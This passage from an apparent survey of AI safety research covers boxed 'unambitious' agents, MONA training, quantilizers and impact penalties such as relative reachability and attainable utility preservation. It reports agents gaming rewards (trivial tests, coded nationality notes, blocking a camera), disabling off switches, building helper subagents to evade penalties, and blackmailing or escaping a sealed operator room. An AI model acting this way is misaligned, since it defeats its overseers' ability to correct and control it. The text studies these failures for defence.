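Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2020), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, designed an agent to meet this condition. Its computer is in a sealed room with a human operator, and the agent can only print text on a screen. The operator types replies and gives rewards between 0 and 1. The work is divided into episodes, and the agent tries to maximize its reward for the current episode only. If the operator presses the button that opens the door, the episode ends before the door opens, and the agent gets 0 for the remaining steps.

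The agent can affect the outside world only through what the operator does after leaving, when the episode's rewards are already final. So the agent gains nothing by persuading the operator to seize a power station. Christiano's earlier proposal for a boxed AI also relied on a time limit and a barrier.

The barrier has to block every signal as well as keep the operator inside. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021), in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, sketch a glass box inside two concrete ones, with a near-vacuum between each pair of walls and a metal cage to block radio waves. The operator types by blocking laser beams. If a leak raises the pressure in either vacuum, the system erases the computer's memory and blows up the room with the operator inside. They also consider whether the operator could signal by blocking neutrinos, and conclude that a human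 body stops only about one every few years.

### What the agent must believe about the room

A perfect room isn't enough, because the agent acts on what it believes about the world, which it has to learn as a *world-model*, a program that predicts its observations and rewards. One model might predict the reward the operator types in. Another might predict the number in the computer's memory later, after somebody outside has had a chance to change it. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, both models fit the agent's experience equally well. An agent using the second model could expect to earn the maximum reward by tricking the operator into changing the memory after the episode.

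Cohen and colleagues dealt with this by making the agent prefer world-models that use little memory during an episode. A model's prior weight is multiplied by β, a number between 0 and 1, for each extra memory cell it uses during the episode, but it can use unlimited memory between episodes. A model that treats the outside world as frozen until the door opens can update that world only after it opens, but a model in which the outside world affects the current rewards has to update it during the episode, which should take more memory.

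They call a world-model *benign* if, roughly, its rewards for an episode don't depend on what that episode's actions cause outside. They proved two main results:

- In the long run, the agent earns at least as much reward as a human mentor would. It asks the mentor to take over for a whole episode when it expects to learn enough from this, and it asks less and less often.
- As β approaches 0, the probability that the agent eventually settles permanently on benign world-models approaches 1.

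The first result assumes that the true world-model and the mentor's true way of acting are among the possibilities the agent considers. The second also assumes that every sufficiently accurate model that isn't benign needs more memory than the true one. To test this assumption, Cohen and colleagues compared the sizes of ten simulated environments with the sizes of the neural networks people had used to master them, and found that larger environments generally went with larger networks. This is weak evidence, because one environment needed a network four times as wide as another with the same number of variables. The comparison also uses unrelated environments, whereas the assumption is about adding the outside world to a model of the same room. Cohen and colleagues presented the data only as a sign that researchers can test the assumption.

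Both results describe what happens eventually, and Cohen and colleagues give only informal arguments about the period before that. Nobody could run the agent as designed, because it would have to simulate the whole world many times.

### Answers that leave the room

The agent can't fill a tank from inside the room, but it can recommend a way to fill one. If the operator rewards it for a convincing plan, it has no reason to choose one that spares the mill, unless the operator knows about the mill and checks. The room removes the agent's motive to use the outside world, but carrying out its advice can still have side effects there.

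Cohen and colleagues accept that the agent may give convincing but wrong answers. They don't consider this dangerous, because people can find the mistake and ask again, or ask the agent for the best argument against its own proposal. This is reasonable for a mathematical proof, which people can check before they rely on it, but less reassuring for a plan to build a dam if the damage appears only after construction.

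They worry more that the agent could blackmail the operator by threatening to cause damage outside unless it gets a high reward. They argue that the agent can act outside only through the operator, who can defeat the threat by doing nothing after leaving. However, this works only if the operator can recognize which later actions would carry out the threat.

### Training an agent not to look ahead

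In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) applied a similar idea to training methods developers already use. Ordinary reinforcement learning teaches an agent to value an action partly for the rewards it makes possible later. An agent may therefore learn to take an early step that looks harmless and increases its reward several steps later, even if no human understands the connection.

MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". It trains each action only on the rewards for that action, which have two parts:

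r_MONA = r_I + r_A

Here r_I is the immediate reward from the task, and r_A is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. The overseer must make this estimate without seeing the action's results. The agent can still carry out long plans, but training reinforces each step only if it brings immediate reward or the overseer expects it to help later. Farquhar and colleagues proved that an agent with this objective, when choosing an action, has an incentive to influence the current rewards but not later states or rewards.

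They compared the two methods in three settings:

| Setting | What ordinary training taught | What the designers wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Writing tests, then code that must pass them | Write tests that are trivial to pass | Write varied tests and good code |
| Reviewing loan applications without using nationality | Hide the nationality in coded notes | Ignore nationality |
| Pushing blocks in front of a camera that counts them | Block the camera, then score twice | Score once |

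MONA prevented the unwanted strategy in all three settings. In the coding task, agents trained with MONA scored lower on the reward measured during training, but higher on separate, high-quality tests. When the researchers let approval depend on outcomes, the unwanted strategies could return, even though the agent still optimized one step at a time.

These experiments were small. The language-model tasks had only two steps, and the camera task took place in a simple grid world. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) reproduced the camera result and began testing learned models as overseers.

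Farquhar and colleagues note that MONA does not prevent an agent from exploiting a flaw in its reward with a single action. In the pump house, an overseer who sees no good reason to connect the agent to the town's power supply would not approve that step, so the agent wouldn't learn to prepare for the dam in this way. But opening the sluice is a single step, and an overseer who doesn't know that the mill depends on the river would approve it, so the agent would learn to stop the mill.

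### How much search a task needs

All these limits also make the agent less capable. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of "Move 37", which the Go program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Top players first thought it was a blunder, and people understood how good it was only after the game. An overseer would probably not have approved it in advance, so an agent trained with MONA might never have learned it. Farquhar and colleagues didn't recommend MONA for the systems of the time, both for this reason and because they thought the risks from those systems were limited. They developed it for systems with strongly superhuman abilities, whose harmful plans people might not recognize.

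The designer could also limit the agent's abilities. Taylor and colleagues note that game developers already restrict how many moves ahead a computer opponent searches, so that people can enjoy playing against it. A developer might similarly tune a system until it could find only adequate plans. But this works only if the system can't get more computing power or build a more capable helper. Taylor and colleagues also consider a safety method unsatisfactory in the long term if it depends on the system never discovering a certain fact or strategy. Limiting what the agent knows can also cause damage, since an agent that doesn't know about the mill can't take care not to stop it.

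For quantilizers, one can calculate how much a harder task costs in safety. Let p be the probability that a random plan from the base distribution solves the task. To be sure of success, the designer has to set q no higher than p, even if the score ranks every successful plan above every failure. The bound on the expected cost is then at least:

(expected cost under the base distribution)/p

If we count only disasters, each with a cost of 1, this is the rate of disasters divided by the rate of successes.

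Filling a tank is easy for the waterworks staff, so p is close to 1 and the quantilizer barely has to depart from what they would do. An attempt to find a new drug might succeed only one time in a million. If the same people would cause a disaster one time in a billion, the bound is 0.001, but if they would cause one one time in a million, the bound rises to 1 and guarantees nothing. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* similarly argues that a single output drawn from a model of a good person is very unlikely to take over the world but equally unlikely to solve problems in quantum chemistry.

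A quantilizer can therefore attempt a hard task safely if disasters are much rarer than successes among the plans people would try. But the designer has to know both rates to set q. Nobody can measure a rate of one in a billion by watching people work, and the rate in a learned model of those people may differ.

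## Measuring impact by lost options, 2018 to 2022

A quantilizer protects the mill only if people rarely stop it themselves. An impact penalty doesn't depend on what people usually do, but it needs a good measure of deviation. Counting changed fluents, as in the pump house example, is crude. Suppose one plan stops the mill for an hour around noon and another burns it down. If the only fluent about the mill is whether it is running at noon, each plan changes one fluent, even though the miller can undo only the first change.

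In 2018 researchers began to measure an action's impact by what can still be done afterward, instead of by how different the world looks. By this measure, burning down a mill has a larger impact than stopping it for an hour, because only the stopped mill can still grind corn the next day.

### Listing the permitted changes

Alexander Turner first tried a different approach, *whitelisting*, in which the designer shows the agent examples of acceptable changes and the agent is penalized for all others. Turner proposed it in *Worrying about the Vase* (2018), written as TurnTrout, objecting that measuring impact as a simple distance between states penalizes fixing a vase as much as breaking one.

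The agent divides what it sees into objects and assigns probabilities to what each might be. If it was nearly sure an object was a vase and is now nearly sure it's a heap of shards, almost all the probability has moved from "vase" to "shards". The penalty is proportional to the probability that moves, unless "vase to shards" is on the list of changes exempt from the penalty.

Turner tested whitelisting in 100 randomly generated grid worlds with noisy simulated sensors, where agents earned reward only for reaching a goal square quickly. An ordinary learning agent broke more than 80 vases, while the whitelisting agent broke none with a reasonable amount of noise. The method also fails fairly safely, because if a designer forgets to permit a harmless change, the agent is less useful but no more dangerous.

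However, the list depends on a vocabulary of object types. Passing a strong magnet over a hard drive destroys the data, but the object is still a hard drive, so the agent gets no penalty. An agent that comes to see a tiled floor as many separate tiles may stop treating the removal of tiles as damage to the floor. Turner also called the agent "clingy", because it had a reason to stop people from making unlisted changes, perhaps by locking objects away. By 2019 Turner was working on measures that need no list of object types.

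### Relative reachability

Victoria Krakovna and other researchers at DeepMind proposed counting the states that the agent can no longer reach. Their measure, *relative reachability*, is easiest to follow on a small grid. A robot moves one square at a time and breaks the vase if it enters the vase's square:

| Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|
| start | vase | goal |
| empty | empty | empty |

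The shortcut through the vase takes two steps, and the detour along the bottom row takes four. The grid has 11 possible states, because the robot can be in any of the other five squares while the vase is intact and in any of the six once the vase is broken.

*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* defines the measure as:

d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) × Σ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)

Here s is the current state, s′ is the baseline state, |S| is the number of states, and the sum runs over every state x. In the simplest version, R(s; x) is 1 if the agent can get from s to x and 0 if it can't. A discounted version sets R(s; x) to γⁿ, where n is the number of steps it takes to get from s to x, so it also penalizes making a state slower to reach.

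If the robot does nothing, it can still reach all 11 states. If it breaks the vase, it can never again reach the five states with an intact vase, so the penalty is 5/11, or about 0.45. The detour keeps all 11 states reachable, so its penalty is 0.

An older method penalized the agent only for losing the ability to return to the baseline state. That penalty reaches its maximum as soon as the agent does anything irreversible, so the agent gets the same penalty for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred. Krakovna and her co-authors compared this penalty with relative reachability in a grid where a box blocks the way to the goal. The robot can push the box down into a corner, where it will stay, or take a slightly longer path and push it to the right. Neither choice lets the robot restore the exact starting state, because even if it pushes the box back from the right, the robot ends up on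 the wrong side of the box. With the older penalty, the robot pushed the box into the corner regardless of the baseline. With relative reachability, it pushed the box to the right, because leaving the box in the corner makes far more states unreachable.

The penalty grows with the amount of damage, but each additional broken vase adds less to it. Ignoring the robot's position, n vases that can each be intact or broken give 2ⁿ states. After k vases break, the robot can reach only 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ of those states, so the total penalty is 1 − 2⁻ᵏ. The first broken vase adds 1/2, the second adds 1/4, and the tenth adds less than 0.001, so an agent that has already broken nine vases has little reason to spare the tenth.

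### Attainable utility preservation

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replaced states with goals. Their method, *attainable utility preservation* (AUP), gives the agent a set of *auxiliary goals* besides its real one. The agent never pursues the auxiliary goals, but it pays for changing how well it could pursue them:

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × Penalty(s, a) / Scale(s)

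Penalty(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

Scale(s) = Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

R is the reward for the real task, λ is the weight of the penalty, and ∅ means doing nothing for one step. Qᵢ(s, a) is the most reward the agent could get on auxiliary goal i if it took action a in state s and then pursued only that goal. Dividing by the scale expresses the penalty as a share of what the agent could achieve anyway.

Suppose the robot in the grid has two auxiliary goals. One gives a point for each step the vase is intact, and the other gives a point for each step the robot is on the starting square. With a discount factor of 0.9, each goal is worth 10 if the robot stays put.

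| First move | Vase intact | Robot at start | Penalty | Share of scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Down | 10 | 9.1 | 0.9 | 0.045 |
| Right, onto the vase | 1 | 9.1 | 9.9 | 0.495 |

Any move incurs a small penalty, because the robot has to walk back before it can earn more points on the starting square. The penalty for breaking the vase is 11 times the penalty for moving down.

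The vase goal in this example already specifies what to protect, which the designer hoped not to have to do. In the experiments, Turner and his co-authors instead generated the auxiliary goals at random, giving each state an arbitrary reward between 0 and 1. None of these goals meant "don't break things", but in the grid with a movable crate, five of them were enough to stop the agent from pushing the crate into a corner. Turner and his co-authors explain this by proposing that the values of different goals rise and fall together, so an action that makes many states unreachable lowers the value of most goals at once.

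"Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation" tested an agent in five small grids, with episodes of at most 20 steps. The agent was supposed to avoid one action per test, which were wedging a crate in a corner, bumping into a person, disabling an off switch, putting a rescued vase back on a conveyor belt, and blocking a pallet on its way to a person.

| Agent | Crate | Person | Off switch | Rescued vase | Pallet |
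|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | fails | fails | fails | passes | passes |
| AUP, with planning | passes | passes | passes | passes | passes |
| AUP, penalizing only losses | passes | passes | fails | passes | passes |
| Relative reachability | passes | passes | fails | fails | passes |

AUP penalizes gains in ability as well as losses because a penalty for losses alone wouldn't count the ability an agent gains by disabling its off switch. An agent that has been switched off can't achieve anything, so disabling the switch leaves it more able to pursue its auxiliary goals than doing nothing would.

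The table understates relative reachability, which was tested with a penalty only for losses and with the inaction baseline, which encourages agents to undo their own good work. Turner and his co-authors expected it to pass all five tests if it used AUP's stepwise baseline and also counted gains. AUP's more lasting advantage is that it requires less computation. Exact relative reachability needs a value for every pair of states, which is 121 pairs in the vase grid but 10¹⁸ in a world with a billion states. AUP needs only one learned value function for each auxiliary goal.

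### Rewarding the ability to do the next task

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, tried to derive a penalty from a reason for caring about side effects. They suggested that side effects matter because people may later want the agent to do something else in the same place. A robot that has broken the vase can't put flowers in it tomorrow. The agent therefore gets a bonus for still being able to do an unknown next task:

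r_aux(s) = β × D(s) × Σ F(i) × Vᵢ(s)

F(i) is the probability of future task i, which is to reach one particular state. Vᵢ(s) is the expected value of γⁿ, where n is the number of steps the agent needs to reach that state. β is the importance of future tasks. D(s) is 1 when the current task ends and 1 − γ before that. *Be Considerate* (2021) considers the special case γ = 1, in which the agent receives the bonus only at the end of the current task.

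In the vase grid there are 11 possible future tasks, each with probability 1/11. With γ equal to 1, a robot that takes the detour around the vase can still do all of them when it arrives, and gets a bonus of β. A robot that takes the shortcut can do only six, for a bonus of 6β/11. The robot will take the detour if the extra 5β/11 outweighs the two steps the shortcut would save.

The bonus also encourages interference. In the sushi world, every future task that involves the dish becomes impossible once the customer eats it, so the agent gains by taking it first. Krakovna and colleagues worked out when this happens in a world with two states, one that the agent can preserve and an irreversible one that follows by default. With γ = 0.99, the agent avoids interfering only if tasks about the default state are at least 100 times as likely as tasks about the preserved one.

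To prevent this, they added an imaginary *reference agent* that does nothing during the current task. When the next task begins, both agents try to do it, and the real agent earns the bonus only once both have succeeded. By then the customer has eaten the reference agent's sushi, so saving the dish earns nothing. In a world without chance, the value of each future task becomes:

min(Vᵢ(s), Vᵢ(s′))

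Here s′ is the reference agent's state. This value can never exceed Vᵢ(s′), and doing nothing achieves exactly Vᵢ(s′), so no interference can raise the bonus. In worlds without chance, the method therefore creates the same incentives as relative reachability with the inaction baseline. The proof doesn't carry over to worlds with chance, because two agents that start from the same state may finish at different times. The real agent can then gain by making its own success quicker or more certain.

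Krakovna and colleagues tested the method in five grids. The last two were versions of the puzzle game Sokoban, in which the agent collects coins and can get to them faster by pushing boxes into positions from which nobody can retrieve them. The numbers are the average bad outcomes per episode:

| Agent | Sushi taken | Vase | One box | Two boxes | Three boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
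| Bonus for reversibility | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future tasks, no reference agent | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Future tasks, with reference agent | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| The same, estimated by a neural network | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

The reversibility bonus failed when the task required something irreversible, such as collecting a coin. The exact future-task method worked wherever it could run, but it ran out of memory on a grid with three boxes and three coins. The neural network could handle that grid, but its agent still spoiled about one box in three.

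### A world with billions of states

Carroll Wainwright and Peter Eckersley introduced the game SafeLife in *SafeLife 1.0* (2019). It has billions of states, whereas the grids in Turner's 2019 experiments had only dozens. The game is based on Conway's Game of Life, in which each cell of a large grid lives or dies depending on how many of its neighbours are alive. The agent walks around the grid creating and destroying cells, and it can disrupt a moving pattern just by coming close. Wainwright and Eckersley thought that reachability and attainable-utility penalties needed further research before anyone could apply them to worlds this large.

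Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) applied attainable utility preservation (AUP) to SafeLife in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*. Random rewards for individual states would have been far too hard to learn, so they used a single auxiliary reward. The agent first acted at random for 100,000 steps, and a neural network learned to compress its observations into one number, which served as the reward. The agent spent the next million steps learning how much of this reward it could obtain, and the last 3.9 million learning the real task with the AUP penalty.

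They measured side effects by how far the green patterns, which the task reward ignored, ended up from where they would have been without the agent. These are the results compared with an agent trained without a penalty:

| Task | Reward | Side effects |
|---|---|---|
| Build grey patterns | higher | 28% |
| Build grey patterns among more green cells | lower | 63% |
| Remove red cells | about the same | about 75% |
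| Build grey patterns while yellow cells appear at random | 111% | 39% |

Impressively, an arbitrary number could protect patterns nobody had mentioned, but the agent that removed red cells still did three-quarters of the damage. A much simpler penalty, which roughly counted the cells that differed from the start, prevented more damage in that task and in the one with more green cells, although the agent earned less reward. Counting changes suited those tasks because their worlds stand still unless the agent acts, and because the test measured changes to cells. When yellow cells kept appearing, the simple penalty made the agent wander and usually earn nothing.

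The main tests put each agent on the same eight levels it had trained on. In another experiment, every episode used a new level, and agents with AUP still caused less damage than agents without it, though side effects tended to increase with the number of levels. Turner and colleagues couldn't explain why four or eight auxiliary goals worked worse than one, even though more goals had reduced side effects in the small grids.

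The agent's behavior depended heavily on the weight of the penalty. The main results come from a final weight of 0.1. At 0.5 the agent was more cautious, and at higher weights it stopped moving. The 2019 grids had a similar threshold. Reaching the goal ended the episode, which reduced the value of every auxiliary goal to zero. The penalty therefore equalled the whole scale, and the net reward for finishing was 1 − λ, where λ is the weight. With λ above 1, the agent never finished.

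### Helpers that the penalty overlooks

Stuart Armstrong had shown that an agent can get around the stepwise baseline by building a second agent and then doing nothing. In *Subagents and impact measures*, a series of posts from 2020 onward, he developed this into an objection to AUP in particular. *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* gathers the argument in one place.

AUP penalizes an agent only for changes in what *that* agent could achieve. Suppose the agent in the pump house builds a helper that takes over the town's power station and dams the river. A powerful helper can keep the first agent's prospects steady by obstructing it if it has become too capable, or promising to assist it if it has become too weak. An *Appendix* to the series points out that the helper may never have to keep such a promise, because the penalty counts what the agent could achieve by asking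 for help, even if it never asks. The appendix extends the argument to the inaction baseline, where it works less well, especially if the world is changing on its own.

A helper lets an agent gain more power than the penalty was meant to allow, but it doesn't let the agent lose more. A penalty on losses alone is therefore harder to evade when it uses the inaction baseline. However, such a penalty also lets an agent disable its off switch.

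The designer could also penalize any increase in anyone's abilities, but then the agent would have a reason to stop people from becoming more capable. It would be useful to hold the agent responsible for whatever its helper does, as parents are sometimes held responsible for what their child breaks. But people decide such cases with elaborate rules that consider the child's age and other factors, and nobody has reduced these rules to a short formula. It's unclear how free the helper would be, because it has to keep the first agent's prospects unchanged on every auxiliary goal at once, and with many varied goals this might limit it considerably.

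### Gains that cost almost nothing

An agent may not need a helper to avoid AUP's penalty. AUP compares acting now with waiting one step and then doing the best one can. If an opportunity will still be there after the wait, taking it now barely changes what the agent can achieve.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli noticed that the penalty for disabling an off switch can be very small. Suppose an auxiliary goal earns one point for every step the agent stays on. With their discount factor of 0.996, the goal is worth 250 if the agent disables the switch now, and 249 if it waits, because it can still disable the switch at the next step. The penalty is the difference of 1, divided by a scale of 249 and multiplied by the penalty weight λ. This comes to about 0.004λ, which is tiny compared with the reward of 1 for reaching the agent's main goal.

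The same limit applies to every gain in a world that stays still while the agent waits. Let V be the most an auxiliary goal can earn from the current state, with no negative rewards. No action can be worth more than V, and waiting one step is worth at least γV. The largest possible gain is (1 − γ)V and the scale is at least γV, so the penalty for a gain is at most:

λ × (1 − γ)/γ

That is again about 0.004λ. Turner and colleagues fixed the off-switch test with rollouts. If the agent doesn't disable the switch now, the rollout ends with the agent switched off, so disabling it has a large penalty. But this works only for opportunities that expire. The town's power station still stands at the end of the rollout, so an agent that can take it over at any time already counts as having that ability. AUP penalizes the agent if taking the electricity destroys other options, but hardly at all for the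 control it gains.

### Options that nobody values

Relative reachability gives every state the same weight. Suppose the robot can reach the pump house only by crossing a meadow, and it permanently crushes some blades of grass on the way. If each blade is either whole or crushed and the mill is either usable or ruined, crushing the first blade adds 1/2 to the penalty, as much as ruining the mill would have. After ten crushed blades, ruining the mill adds only 1/2,048. Random auxiliary goals don't give the mill extra weight either, since they are as likely to involve the grass as the mill.

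*Penalizing side effects* suggests weighting the states, perhaps with weights learned from people's feedback. AUP's designers could choose auxiliary goals that people care about, for example by first training the agent to look after vases and clean floors. Both approaches require someone to tell the agent what matters, which these methods were meant to avoid.

Lindner and colleagues traced the difficulty to the impact penalty's role as a rough substitute for part of the reward. The reward a designer wants covers both the task and how the agent should treat its surroundings, and the second part is much harder to write. The penalty works to the extent that changes tend to be for the worse, but it also discourages good ones. If the AI in their chemical plant example found a free way to remove carbon dioxide from the air, an impact penalty would discourage it from doing so.

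They also found a flaw in rollouts, which assume the agent does nothing further. When an agent considers a jump, the rollout leaves out any steering it would do before landing. They proposed simulating the agent's actual plan instead. They also suggested treating a high penalty as a signal to ask a person, rather than letting the agent decide whether to accept it. This would suit the meadow, because the agent could ask one question about grass and apply the answer to every blade.

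Schimpf and Fluri argued in *Open Problems in Negative Side Effect Minimization* that relative reachability, AUP and future tasks all fail three requirements for real-world use. Each method has to learn its values by exploring, so none can guarantee safety when the agent first acts in the real world. The methods also assume that the agent can observe everything, and they can't distinguish a drastic action that helps people from one that harms them.

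Schimpf and Fluri also found that the future-task method protects only what would survive if the real agent did nothing. Suppose a flood would destroy the mill, the cellar and most of the town, and the agent stops it by closing a floodgate. In the reference agent's world the town is under water, so hardly any future task is possible there. Because the formula takes the smaller of the two agents' values, the bonus falls to almost nothing whatever the real agent does, and the agent can then ruin the mill it has just saved with almost no loss of bonus. Schimpf and Fluri's own example was a hostile AI that destroys the Earth in the reference agent's world. They offered arguments rather than experiments, but this argument follows directly from the formula.

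### Learning the real goal later

None of this explains why a designer should choose this kind of penalty over another. In *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022) argued that an agent should keep its options open if it will learn its true objective only after a delay.

They describe a game between a person, who knows the true reward function, and an assistant, who knows only a probability distribution D over possible ones. At some random time t the person reveals the true function, and from then on the assistant pursues it as well as possible. The theorem is about how the assistant should behave until then. Its expected score, with γ as the discount factor, is:

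(1 − γ) × E[R̄(s₀) + γR̄(s₁) + … + γᵗR̄(sₜ)] + E[γᵗ⁺¹ × Power(sₜ)]

R̄ is the average of the possible reward functions, and Power(sₜ) is the average ability to achieve them from state sₜ, much as in Turner's earlier theorems about power. In the proof, the assistant can't tell the reward functions apart before time t, so only their average affects its score until then. Afterwards it does as well as the state it has reached allows, and averaging this over D gives the power term.

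In the pump house example, suppose everyone agrees that the tank should be full at noon. With probability q, the operators will also announce at noon that they want the mill running in the afternoon, which would be worth one more point. If nobody can restart a stopped mill and there is no discounting, the hand pump is worth 0.95 + q and the dam is worth 0.9999. The agent should therefore pump by hand if q is above about 0.05.

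The theorem makes strong assumptions:

- The world has a finite number of states, and the assistant can observe them all.
- The assistant knows D and can't learn anything more about the true objective before time t.
- The person reveals the whole reward function at once, and doing so doesn't otherwise affect the world.
- The time of the announcement doesn't depend on what the assistant does.

The designer of the pump house still has to think of the mill, or at least use a distribution D broad enough to include objectives that depend on it. If D gives every such objective zero probability, q is zero and the agent builds the dam.

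The last assumption rules out an assistant that prevents the announcement. This matters because the power term rewards the assistant for gaining abilities, which AUP penalizes. Turner and colleagues warn that an agent seeking power in a world it shares with people might stop them from correcting it.

If the person has the same probability p of revealing the objective at every step, the problem becomes much easier to compute. The best behaviour before the announcement is then the same as for an agent with the reward:

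R̄(s) − p/(1 − p) × [average value from the inaction state − average value from s]

This has the form of an impact penalty. Its weight, which designers had been setting by trial and error, now depends on how soon the designer expects to correct the agent. If the designer expects to do so after about ten steps, p is 0.1 and the weight is 1/9. The inaction baseline makes no difference here, since the agent's actions can't change the state it would have reached by doing nothing. Turner and colleagues didn't manage to derive AUP itself, with its absolute values and stepwise baseline, as a solution to the game.

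Turner and colleagues tested agents in the crate grid and the grid with a pacing person by giving them a new objective after ten steps. Over 1,000 random objectives, AUP did better than an agent with no penalty in 78 percent of cases in the crate grid but only 49 percent in the grid with the person, and they were unsure why the results differed. When the new objective was the one the tests were designed around (reach the goal without the side effect), AUP did far better in both grids. It did only slightly worse when that objective was reversed, so it had kept open the option of doing the opposite of what its designers wanted.

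### Main safeguard or seat belt

Supporters of these penalties rarely claimed that one would be enough. In the 2018 post, TurnTrout conceded that even an ideal form of whitelisting couldn't make an otherwise dangerous agent safe. An off switch can't either, but a safeguard can be worth having even if it isn't sufficient. A commenter replied that the method seemed helpful for housecleaning robots but would stop helping at some point between those and a superintelligence. The commenter also feared that a large literature on not breaking vases would give people a false sense of security and draw the field away from the systems that matter most.

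The breakdowns support the commenter's point about very capable agents. Only a capable agent can build a helper or take over a power station, and neither was possible in the grids. This is a reason to avoid relying on the penalty alone, not to leave it out. Turner and colleagues drew this conclusion from SafeLife, warning developers not to "blindly rely on even a well-tested side effect penalty". They also expected that a company under competitive pressure might drop a penalty that lowered performance.

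A more ambitious hope was that low impact could make a powerful system safe to use for one difficult job. Yudkowsky's "strawberry problem" asks for an AI that puts two strawberries, identical down to the cells, on a plate and does nothing else. The job needs technology far beyond what people had at the time, so an AI that did only this would be both powerful and contained. Schimpf and Fluri thought such an AI might still not be enough, because an AI that people trust might have to do something drastic, such as disabling the hardware that a hostile AI could run on. A reader suggested that the AI could instead stop, report the side effect it foresees, and let a human supervisor decide. One of the pair liked the idea but replied that almost every decision closes off some option, so the supervisor would have to make nearly all of them, and might not understand the plans anyway.

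By 2022 Turner's doubts were about training. An appendix to the Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli paper calls the work "a very small contribution" to building agents that complete a task and then stop. A reward formula specifies what a designer wants an agent to care about, but training with it may produce an agent that cares about something else. The appendix names reliably training any chosen motive into an AI as the top technical challenge in alignment, and a better deviation measure wouldn't solve it.

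## The logical and the penalty approaches compared, from 2021

Logicians had worked out how to predict what a plan changes, and machine-learning researchers had looked for ways to give an agent an incentive to change less. In 2021 Toryn Klassen and Sheila McIlraith began to combine the two approaches in a planner. McIlraith had developed a procedure in 1997 that compiled causal laws into successor state axioms.

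*Planning to Avoid Side Effects (Preliminary Report)*, by Klassen and McIlraith, compares the problem of incomplete goals to the frame problem. In both, people leave things unsaid and the program has to fill the gaps sensibly. Minimizing change is one way to do that. Circumscription minimizes change when predicting what a plan does, while Klassen and McIlraith's planner minimizes it when choosing a plan.

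### Changed facts and lost goals

The full version, *Planning to Avoid Side Effects* (2022), by Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues, uses STRIPS-style lists of each action's effects and defines three kinds of side effect:

- A *fluent side effect* is a change in a fluent that the goal didn't ask for.
- A *goal side effect* occurs when another agent could have reached a certain goal before the plan but can't afterwards.
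- A *policy side effect* occurs when another agent's policy (its rule for choosing actions) would have reached a goal before the plan but no longer does.

In the pump house example, opening the sluice has two fluent side effects, one on the river and one on the mill. If the miller wants to grind corn in the afternoon and has no other way to do it, opening the sluice also has a goal side effect. If the miller could turn the millstones with a horse instead, he can still reach his goal but not in his usual way, which is only a policy side effect.

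Klassen and colleagues illustrate this with a robot truck in the Canadian wilderness. The truck has to reach a factory, but it leaks oil on every square it touches, and animals can't enter oily squares. A beaver may want to reach a tree or some wood, and a raccoon may want to wash its hands in a fountain. If the truck drives straight to the factory, it cuts the animals off from all three. It can also clean up to three squares on the way. If it cleans the right three, the beaver can still reach the tree but not the wood, and the raccoon can reach the fountain by a new route. Preserving all three goals would require cleaning four squares.

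The planner gave these results:

| What the planner minimized | Fluents changed | Policies blocked | Goals lost | Planning time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 17 | 3 | 3 | 0.5 s |
| Changed fluents | 13 | 3 | 3 | 20.2 s |
| Blocked policies | – | 1 | – | 6.5 s |
| Lost goals | – | – | 1 | 38.0 s |

Minimizing the number of changed fluents avoided four changes but helped none of the animals. In another test, where robots painted floor tiles, it reduced the changes from six to two but blocked a goal that the ordinary plan had left achievable. The number of changes is therefore a poor measure of harm, even when the planner predicts every change correctly.

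### How the planner counts

An ordinary planner can do this counting if the problem includes extra bookkeeping steps. To minimize changed fluents, the planner first reaches its goal and then takes one such step for each remaining fluent. The step adds 0 to the plan's score if the fluent has kept its value and 1 if it hasn't, so the complete plan with the lowest score leaves the fewest of these fluents changed.

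Counting lost goals takes more work. After reaching its own goal, the planner saves a copy of the world and looks for a way another agent could reach the first goal on the list. It then restores the copy and tries the next goal. Each goal it gives up on adds a penalty, which the designer can set to the probability that the next agent will want that goal. The best plan is then the one least likely to stop the next agent from reaching its goal.

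Klassen and colleagues ran 12 test problems. Ordinary planning took at most half a second on each, while minimizing lost goals took between 14 and 97 seconds, plus up to 49 seconds to prepare the problem. The evidence of benefit is limited, because the ordinary plans lost goals in only five of the problems, three of which were versions of one problem. In those five, the goal-preserving plans lost a goal only in the wildlife example.

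The method considers only what the next agent can do after the plan ends. If an agent leaves the front door unlocked during a shopping trip and locks it on returning, the method doesn't count the unlocked door. Klassen and McIlraith suggested catching this by adding up the changes at every step of the plan, but left the computation for future work.

Considering other agents corrects one weakness in penalties such as attainable utility preservation, which are based on the acting agent's own abilities. If a tall robot puts a tool on a high shelf, it can still reach the tool, but shorter agents can't. But the designer then has to list what other agents might want. Klassen and colleagues warn that a robot protecting the listed goals might disrupt unlisted ones more than it would have otherwise.

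### Models that nobody wrote by hand

Researchers in classical planning had given side effects little attention, partly because one person usually wrote both the model and the goal. That person included the fluents the task needed and knew which should change. Klassen, McIlraith and Muise, in *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models*, warn that this will no longer be true when programs learn models from data. A learned model might contain thousands of fluents, and someone who writes the goal "the tank is full" may not know that most of them exist.

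They list six ways in which a goal can then end up incomplete:

- The person doesn't realize that the side effect can happen.
- The person misunderstands a fluent, for example by not knowing how small an object must be to count as "small".
- The person doesn't know that the model has a fluent for the thing they want to protect.
- The model has no such fluent.
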